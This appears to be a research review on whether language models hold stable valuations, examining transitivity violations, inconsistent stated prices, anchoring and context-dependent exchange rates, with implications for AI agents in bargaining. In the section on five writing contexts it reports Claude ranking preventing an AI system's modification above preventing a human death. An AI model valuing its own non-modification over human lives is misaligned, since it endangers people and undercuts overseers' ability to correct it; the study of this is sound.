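In the Bradley–Terry model, as in the Thurstonian model, a larger gap between two scores makes the choice more predictable. But Bradley–Terry has no σ. Every item is equally noisy, so the probability of choosing one item over the other depends only on the gap.

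Choices must therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if P(i over j) and P(j over k) are both at least one half, P(i over k) must be at least as large as the larger of them. Suppose an agent picks the bicycle over the lamp 70% of the time and the lamp over a mug 80% of the time. The value gap between the bicycle and the mug is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and the agent must pick the bicycle over the mug at least 80% of the time.

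To test this, the researchers ranked the items by the average share of comparisons each one won. They measured how far the choices in each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and averaged the shortfalls. Some shortfall will occur by chance, because each percentage comes from a limited number of answers. So they fitted a rule in which the probability of choosing one item over another only ever rises with the gap between their average shares, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly all cases, the models' real answers had a larger shortfall than the simulations.

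The result held within each combination of instruction version and order, so mixing prompts doesn't explain it. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.09, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. An excess of 0.09 means that probabilities fell short by nine percentage points more than chance would produce, averaged over all triples.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several internally consistent orderings. Together, these can produce a cycle even though none of them contains one. Suppose an agent ranks three items from best to worst as bicycle, lamp, mug on a third of its runs, lamp, mug, bicycle on another third, and mug, bicycle, lamp on the rest. Two times in three, it prefers the bicycle to the lamp, and it prefers the lamp to the mug and the mug to the bicycle equally often. In 1785, Condorcet described the same paradox in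 elections.

In their mixture model, the agent first picks an ordering k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it then flips a fair coin, and otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with that ordering's scores:

```
P(i over j) = Σₖ π(k) · [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) · e^θₖ(i) / (e^θₖ(i) + e^θₖ(j)) ]
```

The fit allows up to five orderings. Since some may have very little weight, the researchers report an effective number, which is e raised to the entropy of the weights. Two orderings with equal weight count as 2. For the human participants in Moral Machine, the researchers found three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of about 2.6.

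| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

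Numbers marked with an asterisk are unreliable because their fits failed the researchers' convergence checks. Values near 5 are also doubtful, because the fitting procedure allows at most five orderings, and in tests on simulated data with five orderings, it recovered the less common ones poorly.

One ordering is enough in eight of the 28 cases, and nearly enough in a ninth. Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas fit a single ordering that places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals, much like the most common human ordering. The same model needs about three orderings for jokes, so a model can have a single scale for one kind of choice and not for another. Gemma 3 12B, from the same developer, ranks the people in the dilemmas in an order almost unrelated to Gemma 4's, with a correlation of 0.06. A seller who had studied one model's ranking would know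 almost nothing about the other's, despite the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found.

### When a preference is a guess

Half of these tasks have right answers. In the tasks on populations and half-lives, a "preference" is only a guess about the facts. When a model picks Denver over Boston as the larger city, its choice is not evidence that it likes Denver more. If the model has several orderings, it has made several inconsistent guesses.

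The mistakes cluster on particular items. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it 41st out of 50 in its dominant ordering and third, almost level with New York, in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Qwen 2.5 14B has a similar problem with Louisville.

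A valuation can contain guesses of this sort. A bicycle's worth to a buyer depends partly on facts, such as how long it will last and what others charge. A buyer with settled probabilities can average over the possibilities, as in Harsanyi's scheme. But if an agent instead treats the bicycle as nearly new on 41% of its runs and as nearly worn out on the others, its valuation would change from run to run even though its tastes stayed the same.

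The experiment can't establish that anything like this happens inside a run. The fit uses only the total number of times each item beat each other item, and the model received every question separately, so we can't tell from the data whether a run that rates Denver highly in one comparison would do so in the next. Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation may create an agent with its own desires. An ordering that lasted for a whole conversation would fit this. If the ordering changed with every question, a seller would have nothing to discover. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings.

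Some of the orderings might also come from differences between the prompts. Two of the four versions of the joke task told the model to play a professional comedian, and the fit pooled all four. Violations of transitivity remain when each prompt is checked separately, but that check doesn't show that the number of orderings stays the same.

### What unequal noise explains

Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ordering can explain the choices, whatever the noise. They state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Thurstone's model does if every item has the same standard deviation, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which sets every σ to 1. But it can violate strong stochastic transitivity when σ differs between items, as it can in the model used by Mazeika and colleagues, who fit a separate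 σ for each outcome.

Suppose an agent chooses between $70, $60 and a bicycle it knows little about. Let their mean utilities be 2, 1 and 0, and their standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 10. By the Thurstonian formula, the agent picks $70 over $60 with probability of about 1.00, $60 over the bicycle with probability 0.54, and $70 over the bicycle with probability 0.58. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last number to be about 1.00, so the agent violates it. Yet the agent has one ordering, and its choices are sensible, since someone who is sure that $70 is better than $60 but has no firm view of the bicycle would choose in much the same way. Comparisons between goods and money are especially likely to produce this pattern, because the value of something like a second-hand bicycle is much less clear than the value of a sum of money.

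Unequal noise can't produce a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time. In the Thurstonian formula, P(x over y) exceeds one half exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y). A majority cycle would therefore require μ(A) > μ(B) > μ(C) > μ(A), which is impossible. The same reasoning applies if the noise in different options is correlated, as long as it follows bell curves.

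A milder rule also holds in Mazeika and colleagues' model. If an agent favours i over j and j over k, then P(i over k) can't be lower than the smaller of the other two probabilities. This is because the gap between i and k is the sum of the gaps between i and j and between j and k, while the noise in comparing i with k is at most the sum of the noise in the other two comparisons. In the example, 0.58 is above 0.54, as the rule requires. A triple that clearly broke this rule would count against the model, but one that broke only the stronger rule would not.

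Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that many of the violations have a cause other than multiple orderings. If multiple orderings were the main cause, models with more of them should tend to have larger violations. On the moral dilemmas, however, Gemma 4 31B has one ordering and an excess shortfall of 0.033, while GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four orderings and a smaller excess of 0.026. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has one ordering and an excess of 0.077, while DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four orderings and an excess of 0.021. Unequal noise is one possible explanation for the violations with a single ordering.

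It could also explain part of what happens with Denver. A city whose size a model is very unsure of would have a large σ, and violations would cluster around it. But with one broad bell curve, Denver should win more often as its opponent gets smaller, whereas with the two kinds of ordering described above, it should win about 41% of the time against nearly every city between third and 41st place. Similarly, in a sale, one noisy valuation would make acceptance fall smoothly as the price rises, while two distinct valuations would make it fall in steps.

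Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture model to the rest, and found that it predicted the held-out choices as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though several models had effective numbers of two or more there. But all the alternatives they tested gave every item equal noise. Nobody has yet compared the mixture with a single ordering that has a separate σ for each item, so the result doesn't count against the model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

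No Thurstonian model with one set of means can reproduce a majority cycle. Chawla and colleagues give one example of such a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. The cycle is real only if the reported percentages are accurate. Fifty items make 19,600 triples, and a few chance answers can reverse a majority when two items are nearly tied, so some cycles could appear by chance. One case can't establish how common real cycles are, and the reported tests measure violations of a stronger rule, which can be broken without a cycle.

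Two other studies use tests that unequal noise wouldn't invalidate. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts majority cycles in models' choices between films and compares the total with simulations of coin flips and of a Bradley–Terry chooser. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) looks for one ranking of seven moral principles that a model's choices follow at least half the time, and then for one that they follow at least 90% of the time. The 50% requirement permits any amount of noise, equal or not, as long as the majority choices fit one ranking. The 90% requirement is closer to what a seller would want, because an agent that follows its ranking only 55% of the time is hard to bargain with even if the ranking is real.

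The two main experiments also differ in how hard their comparisons are. Many random pairs from Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes are easy because one outcome, such as an asteroid strike, is clearly worse. A model could get these right and be erratic about close calls, yet still have high overall accuracy. Chawla and colleagues' items are much more alike, such as jokes, or pedestrians who differ in age and profession. Bargaining depends on close calls. A seller already knows that the buyer's agent would pay $1 for a bicycle but not $10,000, and needs to know whether it would pay $65 or $75. An accuracy of 92% over all pairs gives little assurance about comparisons this close.

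## Experiments that ask for prices in money

A choice between a bicycle and a lamp shows which one an agent prefers, but not how much it would pay. To find that out, researchers can ask the agent to state a price, or they can vary the price and see where its choices change. If the agent has a determinate valuation, both methods should give the same amount, whatever the wording, but in several recent experiments they didn't.

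### Two questions with one answer

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Every prompt included a short statement from an imaginary customer, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." Some prompts described an item without a price and asked for the most this customer would pay for it. Others described two offers with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. A positive answer means the second offer is better, because it could cost more and still match the first.

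The prices are therefore the model's estimates of what somebody else would pay. They are not evidence of what the model itself values, because a model that valued nothing could still answer well. They matter for bargaining because an agent has to make this kind of estimate when its principal has named no limit.

To compare the answers, Ford and colleagues assume quasi-linear utility, which means that an offer's utility is the item's worth in dollars minus its price:

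```
U(x, p) = U(x) − p
```

Here x is the item and p its price. The worth U(x) can be any number, so the assumption doesn't restrict what the customer likes about flights or rooms.

Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay at most 200 for room A and 250 for room B, and the hotel charges 180 and 240. Room A would leave the customer 20 better off and room B only 10, so A is better by 10. But the model estimates in a direct comparison of the offers that B's price could rise by 15 before the customer became indifferent, which makes B better by 15. The two estimates differ by 25, and a booking agent's choice of room would depend on which question its designer had used. Ford and colleagues call the check for this discrepancy P2.

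Their other check, P1, uses only comparisons between offers. Suppose the same model answers that a third room, C, matches A when C costs 5 more, and that B matches C when B costs 4 more. Then B should match A when B costs 9 more, but the model's direct answer was 15.

Both checks compare averages over repeated answers, so a model can pass even if its individual answers vary. The researchers also fitted a single set of item values to all the average answers and measured the typical error that remained. For the two rooms, the values that best fit the two maximum prices and the direct comparison are 191.67 for A and 258.33 for B. Each of the three answers is then off by 8.33, or 4% of the average listed price, although the original disagreement was 25, or 12%. The overall error can therefore be small even when answers about particular offers disagree by more.

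### What six models answered

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times, always in a separate prompt with no record of earlier answers. They fitted values separately for nine groups of questions, one group per customer, with three customers for each kind of item. For five of the models, they could reject the hypothesis of a single utility function in all nine groups, and for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, they could reject it in four.

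| Model | Groups rejected | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | P2 comparisons that fail | P2 comparisons that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
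| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The errors are percentages of the average listed price. Qwen's errors are the largest of the six for flights and hotels, and near the middle for apartments. Qwen has fewer rejections because its answers vary more between calls, which makes inconsistency harder to tell from chance.

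For flights and apartments, the errors range from 1.6% to 6.1%, or roughly $8 to $18 on a flight and $38 to $142 on a month's rent. For hotels, they range from 18.9% to 44.9%, or $104 to $247 a night, but these figures aren't directly comparable with those for flights and apartments. The hotel rooms differed only in their rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars), and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000, so some questions were about a half-star room at $1,000 a night. The hotel fit also had only three item values to match 23 average answers, while the flight fit had 19 values for 38 answers. A fit with fewer values to adjust leaves more error even if the model is no less consistent.

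A P2 comparison reverses when the two methods clearly favour different offers. This happened in 2.1% to 12.5% of each model's 48 comparisons, far less often than the two methods gave clearly different amounts. The models were thus much more consistent about which offer was better than about how much better it was. That is somewhat reassuring for a customer who wants a booking, but a seller needs to know the amount to set a price.

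P1 failed in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, but the failures were usually smaller and almost never reversed the preferred offer. The errors grew when the researchers divided one change, such as a longer flight, into more steps. GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with 16, and GPT-5.5's rose from 5.8% to 11.6%. Slightly exaggerated answers at each step would add up in this way, although the test divided only four changes into steps.

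A buyer with fixed tastes could also fail P2 because of a limited budget. Suppose a customer has only 200 to spend, but would pay 220 for one room and 260 for another if she had the money. Her maximum price is 200 for both rooms, which suggests she values them equally, but in a direct comparison she would say the second is worth 40 more. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes binding budgets, and one of their imaginary apartment hunters mentions "a reasonable rental budget". Budgets should matter less for P1, which doesn't involve a maximum price, yet five of the six models failed it in more than a third of comparisons.

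Passing both checks wouldn't fully identify a valuation either. A buyer who insists on a gain of 30 on every item would pass, because the 30 cancels out of every difference.

### Prices inferred from hotel choices

Researchers can also infer prices without asking for them. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on a user's behalf. The rooms differed in price and in features such as the view and access to the hotel club. Each model made 240 choices.

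The researchers fitted a logit model, which works like the Bradley–Terry rule except that each feature of a room adds a fixed amount to its score and each dollar of price subtracts a fixed amount. If a harbour view adds 0.6 and every HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the AI model's estimated willingness to pay for the view is HK$300 (about US$39). The table gives some of the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, first with the rooms in their original order and then with the order swapped. The last column comes from a 2015 study of people by Masiero and colleagues.

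| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, then 193 | 116, then 365 | 264, then 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874, then 1,529 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 849, then 725 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616, then 1,234 | 712, then 747 | 439, then 403 | 122 |

Swapping the rooms tripled GPT-4o's price for the view and cut Llama's by more than half. Some of this change may be estimation error, since GPT-4o's first estimate for the view was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewording the prompts had a similar pattern of effects. Gemini's estimates changed little, GPT-4o's more, and Llama's varied so widely that some were negative, as if the user would pay to avoid a feature.

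Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest of the three, and its choices also fit the logit model best. A capable model can therefore give fairly steady prices when only the wording or order changes. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies in models that are about as recent, but their test was harder because it compared answers to two different kinds of question.

Reusens and colleagues also varied how much detail the prompt included about a feature. When they no longer mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, all three models' prices for access fell by almost half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the harbour view, its price nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the others. They suggest that hotels could use this to manipulate the models, which is probably true. But a club with breakfast is worth more than a club with unspecified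 benefits, so a buyer with a determinate valuation would also change its price. The effects of wording and order are better evidence against fixed prices because those changes add no information.

The estimates also depended heavily on the user. For a budget-conscious student, Gemini always took the cheaper room. For a business traveller whose company paid for everything, its estimated price for club access was HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate was so high because it divides the value of the club by the weight on price, which was close to zero, as makes sense for a traveller who isn't paying. Several smaller models gave no usable prices because they always picked the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices.

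A more direct way to find a threshold is to raise a payment until the model accepts. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) defines the price of an inconvenience to a user as the payment a model accepts half the time. For pain at half the user's tolerance threshold, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at €1 to €5. GPT-4o required almost €150, and Mixtral refused every offer. One model's threshold may therefore be useless for predicting another's.

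Even sums of money don't have a fixed rating. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), ten models rated how they would feel about monetary outcomes. The ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts only when the models could use other ratings as reference points. The ratings also didn't fully match the models' choices.

### Selling for less than the buying price

People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the opposite in small models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They asked each model for the lowest price at which it would sell an everyday object, such as a mug or an umbrella, and the highest price it would pay for the same object. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89.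 The buying price was also higher in every other model they tested.

These prompts addressed the model as the owner or buyer and mentioned no user, so they come closer than the hotel questions to measuring the model's own valuation. But a language model has no use for a mug, and its answer may only reflect what an owner would typically say.

Whether a trader's buying price or selling price is higher affects whether others can exploit them. A person who would sell a mug for no less than $8 and buy one for no more than $5 misses some worthwhile deals, but others can't drain their money by repeatedly selling them a mug and buying it back. An agent that acted on Qwen's average prices could buy a mug for $7.89, sell it back for $5.17 and lose $2.72 each time.

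Tak and colleagues checked whether the model took "sell" to mean that it wanted to be rid of the object. When the prompt said that it did, the average selling price was $3.84. When the prompt said that the object was a gift and that somebody else wanted to buy it, the average was $4.13. Both are below the original $5.17, so a wish to be rid of the object doesn't explain the gap. Tak and colleagues suggest instead that training models to be helpful leads them to quote fair prices rather than prices that favour themselves. Fairness can't be the whole explanation, because a fair price would be the same for buying and selling. The model would also have to favour the other party, asking less as a seller and offering more as a buyer.

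### People's prices also depend on the question

Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same answer. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews more than two decades of experiments in which people violated this assumption. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the best known on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

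| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips | +9 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips | +9 chips |

The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation for these reversals is that people pay more attention to the amounts they could win when they have to answer in money, and more attention to the odds when they choose. When he and his colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

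Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than consulting one they already have. If so, a buyer might have no price in mind before a seller makes an offer.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran the experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. They could end up buying a product with real money, and the rules made it best to answer truthfully. Students whose two digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

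The students' prices were still orderly, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues propose that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices and an early decision fixes one price within it. Somebody who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and happens to agree to $25 will then price a rare wine above $25 to stay consistent. An observer who sees only the later answers will mistake them for the product of stable preferences.

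Unfamiliarity with the product doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, participants first listened to an unpleasant noise, so they knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others considered the same question for 50 cents. When they all named the payments they would require for noises of various lengths, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60.

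Other researchers have repeated these experiments with mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested 392 people and found strong effects, near the middle of the range reported in earlier studies. They combined their data with data from those studies and concluded that the effect is real but varies in size. It is stronger when the arbitrary number is a plausible price.

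Language models also react to such numbers. In the simulated negotiations of *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a high opening offer from the seller led to a higher final price. This is weaker evidence of an arbitrary valuation than the students' answers, because a seller's opening offer, unlike a social security number, can carry information about the product or the seller's limit.

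Ariely and colleagues' explanation of human consistency depends on memory. The models in Ford and colleagues' experiment had no memory of their earlier answers because each question came in a separate prompt, so they couldn't adjust later prices to fit the first. An agent might be more consistent in a long negotiation, where its earlier answers stay in the context, but its prices might still depend on an arbitrary starting point.

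### Whether noise explains the differences

People might have stable preferences but report them with error. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error alone can make people's choices inconsistent with the prices they state.

Suppose 60 people in 100 slightly prefer a safe bet and 40 strongly prefer a risky one. When they choose directly, each person picks their preferred bet 90% of the time, so 58% of choices are for the safe bet. Stating a price for each bet is harder, and the 60 with a slight preference now price the safe bet higher only 55% of the time, while the other 40 still price the risky one higher 90% of the time. The safe bet then gets the higher price in only 37% of pairs, so the majority switches to the risky bet even though nobody's preference has changed.

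O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 747 earlier experiments and found that 80% to 90% of them were consistent with stable preferences. They used a more powerful test for experiments in which the same people both chose and stated prices. Assuming that preferences and noise follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices looked more cautious than prices in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest. They caution that a rejection may be due to wrong assumptions about noise rather than unstable preferences.

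This defence doesn't work for the models that Ford and colleagues tested. Each comparison involves one model and one imaginary customer, so no mixture of people could produce a misleading majority. The researchers also compared average answers, and random errors cancel out in an average if they are as likely to be too high as too low.

Errors in stated prices don't cancel out if they lean in one direction. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) considers a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75, both worth about $4.47 on average. Most people choose the second but put a higher price on the first. The paper's explanation is that people have stable preferences, but when an option is hard to compare with money, the price they state is pulled towards the middle of the scale. If language models make the same mistake, the maximum prices they state for the best and worst hotel rooms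 will be too close together, and P2 will fail even if they always rank the offers correctly. Ford and colleagues' results can't rule this out. A seller who suspected this bias would do better to watch which offers an agent accepts than to ask for its highest price.

### What follows for bargaining

By the standard used here, many people don't have determinate valuations either, yet economists have long modelled human bargaining as if they did. The inconsistencies of language models are a reason to stop modelling AI agents this way only if the agents are less consistent than people, or if their inconsistencies do more damage in trade. Ford and colleagues, whose study had no human participants, propose putting the same questions to people for comparison.

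People can learn to be consistent when inconsistency costs them money. Slovic cites market experiments from the 1990s that finally eliminated preference reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties. But an agent whose weights are fixed is likely to repeat a mistake in the next negotiation unless someone retrains it or puts a record of the loss in its context. Every other buyer who uses the same model is exposed to that mistake too, so a seller has more to gain from finding it than from finding one person's weakness.

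A range of acceptable prices may describe both kinds of buyer better than a single number. For example, GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000 depended on the order of the options. A seller who faces such a buyer needs to know where the range begins and ends, and what influences the buyer's decision inside it. A principal can try to narrow the range by writing a price limit into the agent's instructions.

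## Experiments that change the task or the persona

The experiments on prices changed the question, but an agent can also face the same question in different tasks, such as reviewing a bicycle or haggling over one. A determinate valuation would stay the same in both. Recent experiments suggest that when the task changes, models keep roughly the same order of preference but trade one thing for another at quite different rates.

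### The same choices in five contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) presented the same choices in five contexts. In four, the model's task was to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before picking A or B. The fifth context, which they call neutral, contained only the question. No instruction told the model to be somebody else, although the video script required it to speak as the user.

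Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together made over 1.2 million choices. About half of the choices compared 15 countries, on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The rest compared 50 outcomes like those used by Mazeika and colleagues, involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the choices between outcomes in each context, so each outcome had five utilities for each language model.

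The 50 outcomes kept roughly the same order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order. Rankings within a category changed more, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. World events, including nuclear war, moved least, and animals and human lives moved most. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing the modification of an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

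The exchange rates between outcomes varied even more. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. For the median pair, the result averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude.

To compare the effect of context with that of smaller changes, the researchers used the countries again, with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tested whether its choices differed significantly between two contexts, between paraphrases of the question, and between temperature settings, which control how random the model's sampling is.

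| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A test at this threshold flags about 5% of cases even when nothing has changed, so temperature had no detectable effect and paraphrase had a small one at most. But the comparison covers only one model's country rankings and doesn't show how far a paraphrase would move the exchange rates.

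A question asked without a task seems to be one more context that affects the answer. The results are evidence against treating the neutral answers as the models' real preferences and the others as distortions. On the subjective questions, all five models favoured richer Northern countries more in the neutral context than they did on average, and poorer Southern countries more in the video script. When the models reasoned without a task, they also wrote in a formal, hedged style close to that of the school essay.

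### Why exchange rates matter more than rankings

A reservation price is an exchange rate between a good and money. Suppose an agent would pay 70 for a bicycle, 30 for a lamp and 10 for a mug when it writes a review, but 40, 20 and 10 when it haggles. The ranking is the same in both tasks, but a seller who won't accept less than 50 could sell the agent the bicycle only at the price it would pay in the review task. If instead the lamp and mug prices swapped between tasks while the bicycle stayed at 70, the ranking would change but the bicycle sale would be unaffected.

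A ranking that includes sums of money limits a good's price only to the range between the nearest sums above and below it. This experiment used $1, $100, $10,000, $1 million and $100 million, so a good could rise in value from $150 to $9,000 without passing any of them. Rankings can therefore have a correlation of 0.96 even when the amount a model would give up for something changes greatly.

For human lives measured against $1 million or $100 million, the median factor was about 1.89, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. This assumes that utility is proportional to money. If it isn't, the price could change by much more. Suppose $1 has a utility of 0 and each tenfold increase in the sum adds 1, so that an outcome with a utility of 6 is worth $1 million. If another context raises the outcome's utility to 9, its utility grows by a factor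 of only 1.5, but its price grows a thousandfold, to $1 billion.

Other features of the measure exaggerate the instability. Each ratio divides the largest of five noisy estimates by the smallest, so it will exceed 1 even if the context makes no difference. The ratios also depend on an outcome called "no change", whose utility the researchers set to zero in every context. If a model rates "no change" differently in a Reddit post, every ratio shifts, even if the model's choices between the other outcomes stay the same. For these reasons, and because the study included no ordinary purchases among its 50 outcomes and no negotiations among its tasks, we wouldn't apply the factor of 2.47 to the price of a bicycle.

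### Evidence for stability

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they fitted changed little with wording and language. They also varied the temperature, and the fitted means stayed correlated above 0.99. Their closest test to a change of task used unrelated programming text, a software-repair job that they revealed in ten stages. GPT-4o mini's utilities hardly changed as more of it appeared.

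In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) concluded that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. They asked nine open-weight models where imaginary travellers would fly, and each model answered with probabilities for 300 US airports. Repeated answers from one model soon settled on the same top five destinations. The researchers compared answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. They also ran smaller versions of the experiment with restaurants and household products.

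| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Wording, language, labels, unrelated code | Utilities strongly correlated |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The task that the choice belongs to | Rankings correlated at 0.96, median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47 |
| Huang and colleagues | Details about the traveller or the trip | Divergence of 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Huang and colleagues | Size of the Llama model | Divergence of 0.36 to 0.50 |

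The gap between the last two rows is less clear than it looks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two larger Llama models is too close to the largest prompt effects to be distinguished from them. For Qwen and Mistral, which they measured in a single situation, changing the model's size gave divergences of 0.14 to 0.28, no larger than many of the prompt effects. Their prompts also changed more than wording. The biggest effect came from changing the traveller's age, and older and younger people may well want to go to different places. A model that sent travellers of every age to the same airport would be less informed but no more consistent.

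These studies vary different things, and their results are compatible. The software job was irrelevant to the question that followed it, while the news article and the Reddit post gave the model a reason to choose one way or the other. The studies also use different measures, and exchange rates can change a lot even when the correlation is strong. The models in Huang and colleagues' study were predicting other people's choices, so their disagreements may be about what travellers would choose.

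A seller who knows which model the buyer uses therefore also needs to know what task the buyer has given it. This may not get easier as models improve. Claude, the most capable of the five models in the experiment with writing tasks, was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but such a trend would be compatible with the rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because a model can rank everything consistently within each task and still rank things differently from one task to the next.

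### Stated and revealed preferences

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and a set of concrete scenarios. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

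In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that companies should pay employees by contribution. One scenario described a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others but insisted on equal bonuses. The model attributed this to a desire to maximise his pay. When the scenario put the model in his place, it instead chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

Some of the deviations aren't inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but it wouldn't have a car swerve into two people to save five. Agreeing to the first doesn't commit anyone to the second. Another general question was whether people put looks above financial success when choosing a partner, which is about people and not the model's own preferences.

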